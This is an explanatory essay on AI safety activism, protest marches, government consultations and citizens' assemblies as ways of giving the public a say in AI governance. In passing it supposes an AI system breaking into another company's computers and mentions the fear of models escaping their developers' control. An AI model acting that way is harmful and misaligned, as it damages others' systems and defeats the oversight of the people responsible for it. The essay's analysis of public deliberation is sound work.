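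However, people who share a dislike of AI companies may want different laws. Moving a data centre away from a school would satisfy the parents in Ohio without making the models inside it safer. A law against replacing office workers with AI would not stop a company from training a dangerous system in its own laboratory. Independent testing and legal liability for harm could help both the parents and people worried about extinction. A coalition is therefore most useful to Sherman if he can turn the family's worries into demands for these measures or similar ones.

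### What a movement could cost

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that campaigners should turn to the general public, because experts keep changing their minds about which safety policies would work. A campaign built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would already be out of date. Experts can drop a policy when the technology changes, but members of a movement may feel betrayed if their leaders do.

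AI safety campaigners also have no agreed way to tell when to change course, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Leicht expects a movement that can't see its progress to drift towards more popular causes, such as the environment or general hostility to technology companies.

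PauseAI's experience counts against part of this argument. The group has asked for essentially the same thing, a pause, for three years, and the demand still makes sense after several generations of models. But the group would need experts to settle the details that Leicht worries about, such as which models a pause covers and when it ends.

Leicht also thinks that organisers could make existing public support less persuasive. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He attributes this partly to their belief that ordinary voters opposed the ban. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising those voters, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured.

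Bayes' rule shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that voters care about AI and that they don't. A flood of phone calls has a 60% chance of arriving if voters care and a 10% chance if they don't, so its arrival raises the senator's estimate that they care from 50% to 86%. Now suppose a well-funded group can also produce a flood half the time, whatever voters think. Then:

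chance of a flood if voters care = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

chance of a flood if voters don't care = 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%

The same flood of calls now raises the senator's estimate only to 59%. But this figure assumes that organisers find indifferent voters as easy to mobilise as worried ones. If the group can get people to call only when they already care, its work makes the calls slightly better evidence, because a flood becomes more likely when voters care and no more likely when they don't.

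Finally, Leicht worries that the public will blame respectable researchers for whatever protesters do. The evidence from other movements is mixed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people can tell the two apart, but he doubts that people could do so in AI safety, where protesters and researchers may have the same funders.

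On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The attack linked PauseAI to violence, the kind of association Leicht had warned about. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable because the field raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's fear into political action. One attack is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

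Leicht would prefer separate groups that each represent particular people, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by linking its work to laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups would support safety advocates on particular laws without claiming to speak for the whole field.

Party politics makes choosing allies harder. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that campaigners can't avoid politics when they want governments to license AI or sign treaties, but advises them to keep quiet about subjects such as immigration, because they lose credibility with people who disagree each time they voice an unrelated opinion. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests approaching No Kings, the American protest movement against Trump. That could bring in many new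 supporters but might alienate Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws.

### Two marches in London

The last two protests in the table allow a rough test of these predictions. Both went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, two weeks apart. The climate group Extinction Rebellion was one of the organisers of the December march. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which invited people to that march, listed present harms, including surveillance, misinformation, the theft of copyrighted work and environmental damage, but did not mention human extinction.

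Leicht could take this as evidence that more popular causes will crowd out concern about extinction. But Pull The Plug describes itself as a group of ordinary people worried about their industries, communities and environment, so it isn't clear that the group had abandoned an earlier focus on extinction. PauseAI UK had marched two weeks earlier, still making the same demand as before. One of its marchers wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and compared it to the international ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

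McCoy's prediction did worse. He had told Transformer that conversations about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. By every crowd count, PauseAI's march drew at least that many, with one banner calling AI "the stupidest way to die", and it may have been bigger than the December march. This is compatible with the message tests, because a survey measures how a typical adult reacts, while a march of 1,000 people needs only about one Londoner in 9,000.

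A thousand marchers are also unlikely to frighten a government. Rogers thinks the climate movement succeeded by using many tactics, from street protests to shareholder campaigns, to pursue one agreed goal. AI campaigners also use many tactics, but they have not agreed on a goal. Private persuasion has continued alongside the marches. In September more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Miller sees a model in the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying with mass support. But that campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade, and many of his fellow marchers expect to have much less time.

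### Who is missing

Transformer reported that the San Francisco protesters were mostly men and nearly all white. Women are scarce in technical AI safety jobs, as they are in computing generally. Men were a smaller majority on the 2025 Delphi panel about AI risk than among the AI researchers in the London survey, so AI safety may be somewhat less male than the profession it draws on. AI safety researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Delphi panel had hardly any members from Africa or Latin America.

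The field also has few people from the occupations that AI is changing. Transformer cites a United Nations report that jobs held mainly by women are almost twice as likely to have high potential for automation as jobs held mainly by men. McCoy wants to put the people most affected at the centre of the movement because he expects them to fight hardest. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, has a different reason. He says people cannot design a solution that benefits him if they have never asked anyone like him.

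Neither man's argument shows that the field is wrong about the danger. Whether a model can escape its developers' control doesn't depend on the sex or nationality of the person testing it. But a more varied group might test different things. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and a Swahili speaker is more likely to find out. Singh's point is strongest on remedies. A treaty that let only American and Chinese companies build advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction for everyone, but it would leave India dependent on foreign companies for the technology, so Indians might reasonably want a different treaty.

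## Summits, public consultations and citizens' panels on AI

A government that wants to hear from people outside the AI field can invite them to a summit, ask for written comments or put them on a panel. Governments have tried all three since 2023, and a few AI companies have run their own exercises. Officials and companies have dominated the summits, and hardly anyone has answered the calls for comments. Panels look more promising, although the clearest example of laypeople settling a scientific dispute is fifty years old and was about genes rather than AI.

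### Eight people from Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety rules for their own research. Reporters attended, but the scientists most opposed to the research stayed away. They sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of taking over a decision that should have directly involved the public.

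The public got a chance to take part the following year, when Harvard planned a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory on the scale used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, which ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained microbes. The city council held two packed hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, telling Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. In July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months and set up a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

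James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board's members. In a letter to the council for the City of Cambridge (1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject but had not made up their minds. He chose eight residents, none of whom did genetic research. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor and two doctors.

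Like the LessWrong reader, Sullivan had experts on both sides and no consensus to defer to. He could not suspend judgement, because the universities were waiting for an answer. So he gave the board material from both sides and the power to hire scientific advisers, request reports from Harvard and MIT, and inspect laboratory plans. The members met twice a week for four months and worked rather like a jury, according to Cambridge Day.

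In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH rules, with some extra precautions. The most important was to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board had found this idea in a University of Michigan study.

Scientists on both sides thought the members had understood the material. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had opposed the research and lost, praising the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was impressed too. His one reservation was about how much caution the board required, because the rule about weakened bacteria would have been strict enough for a P4 laboratory. He did not accuse the board of getting the biology wrong. It is harder to tell whether the members changed their minds, because Sullivan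 had looked for people without fixed views.

In February the council turned the board's recommendations into law over Vellucci's objections, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's rules went further than the national ones. According to the National Library of Medicine, they required safety training for laboratory workers and required the committees that oversaw the research to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists. Technicians handle the microbes every day, so they may notice hazards that a professor would miss.

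The process disrupted some research. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy. The last 30-day extension of the ban did not affect Harvard, whose new laboratories would not be ready until May or June, but it delayed work at MIT, where some laboratories were ready.

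The case is an imperfect model for AI for two reasons. The Cambridge board judged a particular kind of laboratory inside the city limits, where the council could enforce its decision, whereas an AI company that dislikes one city's rules can train its models elsewhere. Sullivan also chose the members himself. He seems to have chosen well, but a city manager who wanted a particular answer could have chosen members likely to give it.

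### Who got into the summits

The British government hosted about 150 people, mostly from governments and industry, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven organisations that had attended then published an open letter of protest, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* They objected that the summit had focused on possible future dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination, lost jobs and exploitation.

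The signatories had been invited, so their protest was about influence more than access. They thought AI companies had too much power over the agenda, and Scientific American points out that the official schedule used the industry's term, "frontier AI", for the most advanced systems. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution researcher who attended, said the main discussions left out the people who label data for AI companies.

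Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, compares the €113 million that technology companies spent lobbying the European Union in a year with the roughly €2 million spent by one of the main charitable funds for European groups working on AI. This exaggerates the gap, because it sets an industry's lobbying on every subject against a single fund's spending, but the gap would still be large if there were ten funds of that size. Marsh suggests that the new government institutes for AI safety could use citizens' assemblies, which would give some influence to people who can't afford lobbyists.

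The next summits changed little. Patel and Wilson (2025) write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that few members of the public had a voice at the Paris summit of February 2025 and that civil society had little influence there. In early 2026, small organisations were struggling to be heard on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Swissinfo's *How Can the Public Shape the Future of AI?*

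The United Nations created two new bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue in which countries discuss how to govern it. These give smaller countries a better chance of being heard than a summit organised by one government. They do not give ordinary people a place, and a coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for one. It wants to connect local assemblies to the Global Dialogue. Its supporters include Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a guide for local assemblies. The same month, Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

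In Washington, company heads had even more direct access. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes a 2026 presidential order on AI issued without a hearing or public comment period. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had reportedly spoken to President Trump before he postponed an earlier draft. Nobody outside those conversations knows whether they caused the delay, but nurses and teachers had no similar opportunity to influence the decision.

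### Asking for comments

Anyone can respond to a written consultation, and unlike most opinion polls, it lets people describe what they have seen in their own words, but very few people respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three government consultations: Australia's on responsible AI, Colombia's on a plan for adopting AI ethically, and an American one on whether developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. The percentages in the table refer to the submissions each government published.

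| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Submissions per million inhabitants, roughly | 19 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and business associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Charities and campaign groups | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Government bodies and others | 4% | 1% | 12% |

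The Colombian figure for individuals is misleadingly low because the form asked people about their field of work. A lecturer who responded as a worried parent would probably have counted as a university. Still, nearly 80% of respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, so the Colombian government heard mainly from specialists.

The 241 people who noticed and answered an official American request for comments on "open model weights" are not a cross-section of the country, although the American figure looks much more democratic. A third of them gave no name, though some of these mentioned an occupation, such as artist or systems engineer. The anonymous respondents strongly favoured letting people download models. Australia also held live events with a total attendance of 549, more than the number of written submissions, but did not publish who came.

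Low participation matters when officials cite a consultation as evidence of what the public wants. It would matter little if governments used consultations only to collect arguments, because a good argument is worth reading whoever sends it. Aaronson and Moreno blame the low numbers partly on the governments, which did little to publicise the consultations or explain the subject to people who might have contributed.

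Aaronson and Moreno also judge that officials did not respond to what they heard. They use a five-level scale from specialists in public participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Even at the second level, a government promises to tell people how their comments affected the result. They found that officials in all three countries failed to create this kind of exchange, and called them "unwilling and unable" to do so.

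"Unwilling" is a claim about motives, which are hard to establish from published documents. In July 2024 the American agency recommended against immediate restrictions on downloadable models, as many commenters had wanted, but several companies wanted the same thing, so this doesn't prove that the comments persuaded it. Unless the agency explains its decision, commenters who got the result they wanted can't tell whether their comments made any difference.

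Governments do not always act on majority opinion either. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that between 55% and 77% of American adults in five national polls in 2026 said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected calls for a slowdown.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for how it should behave. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI.

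The organisers recruited a sample meant to resemble American adults in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Pol.is, a website that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first statements, and participants could add their own for others to vote on.

The software then sorted people into groups that tended to vote alike. Simply choosing the most popular statements would have let the largest group write the whole constitution, so the organisers looked for statements that had support in every group. With two groups, the score for a statement is roughly:

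consensus score = share of the first group who agree × share of the second group who agree

Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one accept a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18. If 70% of each group accept a second statement, it has 70% support overall but scores 0.49, so it would be the better candidate for the constitution.

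The organisers removed duplicates and rewrote the chosen statements as instructions for comparing answers, because Anthropic's method uses a constitution to compare answers. A model produces two answers to the same question. Another model picks the one that better fits a principle, and many thousands of these choices train the final system. Anthropic could therefore train one model on the public's principles and another on its own, and compare them.

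The public's list overlapped with the company's but put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reports that the model trained on the public's list gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better, not just more legitimate. The result is encouraging and shows at least that the public's rules were usable, but a model trained on a list that stresses impartiality might be expected to do well on tests of bias, whoever wrote the list.

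The experiment is weak evidence on whether people can master a difficult subject, because participants gave quick reactions to statements on topics such as fairness and did not study anything. They also had little chance to change their minds, since they did not discuss the statements with one another. The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's decisions. The company added a principle to its 2024 models' constitution about respecting the rights of disabled people. But Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with help from the model and a handful of outside experts.

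Other companies' consultations have had similar limits. Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of consulting the public, and she complains that OpenAI never used the results on a scale that matched its reach. Meta came closer to real discussion. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 it held two more such forums, each with over 1,000 participants, on questions about generative AI such as how long chatbots should keep people's data.

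All of these exercises concerned how a product should behave, rather than whether a company should build a more powerful one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "democracy levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards shared control. On any such scale, it matters a great deal who can refuse the result, and in each of these exercises the company could.

### Tables of ten in Taiwan

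Taiwan's government used a panel in 2024 to deal with fraudulent online adverts that used AI to fake videos of well-known people. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do, then chose 447 of the people who replied, matching the group statistically to the population.

Participants met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system displayed transcripts, summarised the discussion, cut off interruptions after five seconds and reminded quiet people to speak. It did not judge the ideas. A group could put forward a proposal only if every member felt they could live with it, a rule Tang describes as consent, if not consensus.

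The mathematics of this rule shows what kind of proposal it favours. If a share *s* of the population cannot accept an idea, and nobody changes their mind, the chance that a random table of ten contains no objector is:

chance of leaving the table = (1 − s)¹⁰

| Share who can't accept the idea | Chance at one table | Tables out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 26 |
| 20% | 11% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

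If a fifth of people cannot tolerate an idea, it fails at nine tables in ten unless discussion wins the objectors over. Tang regards this as an advantage because it stops the most drastic proposals. The rule worked well for fraudulent adverts, which almost nobody but the fraudsters wants. On the pace of AI, it would probably rule out both a complete shutdown and a promise never to regulate. But it still favours less regulation, because companies carry on as before if no table can agree on anything.

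Members had little trouble understanding the problem, which many had seen on their own phones. It is less clear whether they changed their minds, because someone who found a proposal acceptable at the end may also have found it acceptable at the start. Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that July requiring large platforms to check who was paying for adverts. The government already wanted to reduce fraud without censoring the internet, so the panel may have done more to help it choose and defend a method than to change its aims.

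Tang's methods have been well received. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) repeats Tang's figures, in which public trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as Taiwan introduced such innovations. But voters also replaced the governing party in those years, and the country handled the start of the pandemic unusually well, so the increase can't be due to the panels alone.

Rose cites several newer American efforts, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California, as signs of a growing movement. He does not report what their members recommended or whether anyone acted on the recommendations. He once worked on Meta's public engagement programme, so he knows how such exercises run but also has some reason to think well of them.

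In Canada, ordinary people in the Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression made detailed proposals for a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and more openness about decisions made by algorithms. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* discusses them, and also includes warnings from other countries that online participation gives people no real influence unless an institution has committed to act. The Cambridge board had that commitment from the start, because the council that appointed it was waiting for its answer.

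### Which decisions suit a panel

Citizens' panels might handle some questions about AI better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay by a supporter of assemblies, separates four jobs. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these decisions take reflection and rarely have to be made quickly. They are also suited to judging afterwards whether an institution kept to those values.

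Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to finding out why an AI system has just broken into another company's computers, which is a job for specialists. They can play a partial role in choosing an emergency response, by setting limits in advance on what officials may do and checking afterwards whether officials respected those limits.

The essay cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as an assembly that applied values to a hard problem. The convention turned a long-term emissions target into specific policies while considering who would bear the costs, and it is a good example of ordinary people mastering detail. The French government adopted some of its proposals and weakened or dropped others, which shows how much depends on the government's response.

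Rose proposes a similar division of labour, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts put them into practice. But the Cambridge members did more than state how much risk they would accept. They also read the technical guidelines, compared them with another university's report and added a rule about bacteria. A panel with four months and its own advisers can go further into technical matters than either division of labour allows for.

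### A global assembly as a witness

Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly on AI in 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In September 2026, after the heads of three AI companies had said they favoured a slower pace, Landemore and Tang proposed more specifically that the assembly help companies and countries trust one another enough to slow down.

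They describe a race between AI companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China will win if America slows down. Ending the race between the countries would therefore remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, in which everyone would prefer to slow down together but nobody will do it alone. If so, nobody has to force the players to slow down. Each needs only to be confident that the others will, which is harder with more players. Suppose a company will slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will. If it judges each rival separately, then:

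confidence needed in each rival = (2/3)^(1 ÷ number of rivals)

This is 67% with one rival, 90% with four and 95% with eight. A company could think each of its eight rivals is 90% likely to keep a promise and still decide to race, because there is a 57% chance that at least one will break it.

Landemore and Tang say that reassurance on this scale requires a way to verify what companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the first job, but they would not be independent enough to do the second. Landemore and Tang would give that role to an assembly that represented humanity in all its variety and belonged to no company or government. Its members would have no stake in the race, and companies would find it hard to bribe people who had only just been chosen by lottery.

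The argument depends on whether the players are in a stag hunt. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes that would rather win than slow down together, even if he were sure China would keep its word, so no witness could change his mind by reassuring him. The assembly could still matter if voters listened to it, but it would then be pressuring a government rather than building trust between governments.

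Powerful countries might also dislike an assembly chosen by a fair lottery. Of every 100 people in the world, about 18 live in India, 17 in China and 4 in the United States. American politicians would probably object to having so few members. They would also ask whether the members from China could speak freely, and without an answer the assembly might lose the trust of the US government, one of the two governments it most needed to reassure. Giving each country equal weight, or giving more seats to countries that develop AI, would satisfy some critics, but either arrangement would have to be negotiated.

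In her August essay, Landemore answered the objection about power by comparing the results of a global consultation to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, and governments break it daily, but campaigners cite it and states lose some standing when they ignore it. She suggested that countries that refuse to take part might also lose access to joint research or chip supplies. Governments would have to impose those penalties, so the assembly would still depend on the governments it was trying to influence. The declaration also took decades to gain its authority, which is too long for people who fear that AI could escape control within a few years.

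Landemore would like assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, but thinks there may be no time, so she proposes a faster plan with three stages. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. They would produce a draft within months, so there would at least be a text if time ran out. Groups of people would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that would approve, amend or replace the result.

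In 2025, Anthropic showed that the questions can be asked quickly by using an AI interviewer to survey nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and chatbot companies would be collecting and summarising opinions about themselves. Landemore cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any country surveyed, and that their answers tended to understate moral disagreement. She proposes having models from several companies work on the draft together, so that their disagreements are recorded, but admits that a few companies would still control all the models.

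She defends starting with an imperfect process by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. In many countries the correction took more than a century, so the comparison is less reassuring than she intends. The later stages of her plan are a better defence, if somebody funds them after the companies have their draft.

Funding may matter more for the assembly's independence than for its feasibility. Travel, pay and translation for participants would be expensive for a charity but cheap for a government or a large AI company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI companies already fund research on citizens' assemblies and deliberation, and argues that these ideas have taken up too much of the attention given to AI and democracy. An assembly funded by companies would have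 some of the same problems with independence as the evaluators they hire. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that a process begun by companies does not end up belonging to them.

Someone must also choose which experts an assembly hears. Witnesses chosen by Geoffrey Hinton would give it a different picture from those chosen by Yann LeCun. Giving each side equal time would suggest that researchers are evenly split, which surveys do not show. Cambridge dealt with this by giving its board material from both sides and letting members ask for more. A global assembly could do the same when it considers how much risk is acceptable or how fast AI should advance.

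This would be much harder when the assembly acts as a witness. Only a few people would know whether a company had kept to an agreed pace, and most of them would work for the company or have its permission to look. If an assembly received a report as heavily edited as METR's on Anthropic, its members could tell the world only that they trusted the evaluators. To say more, they would need to see the confidential evidence, and each company would have to trust hundreds of strangers, some from rival countries, to keep it secret.
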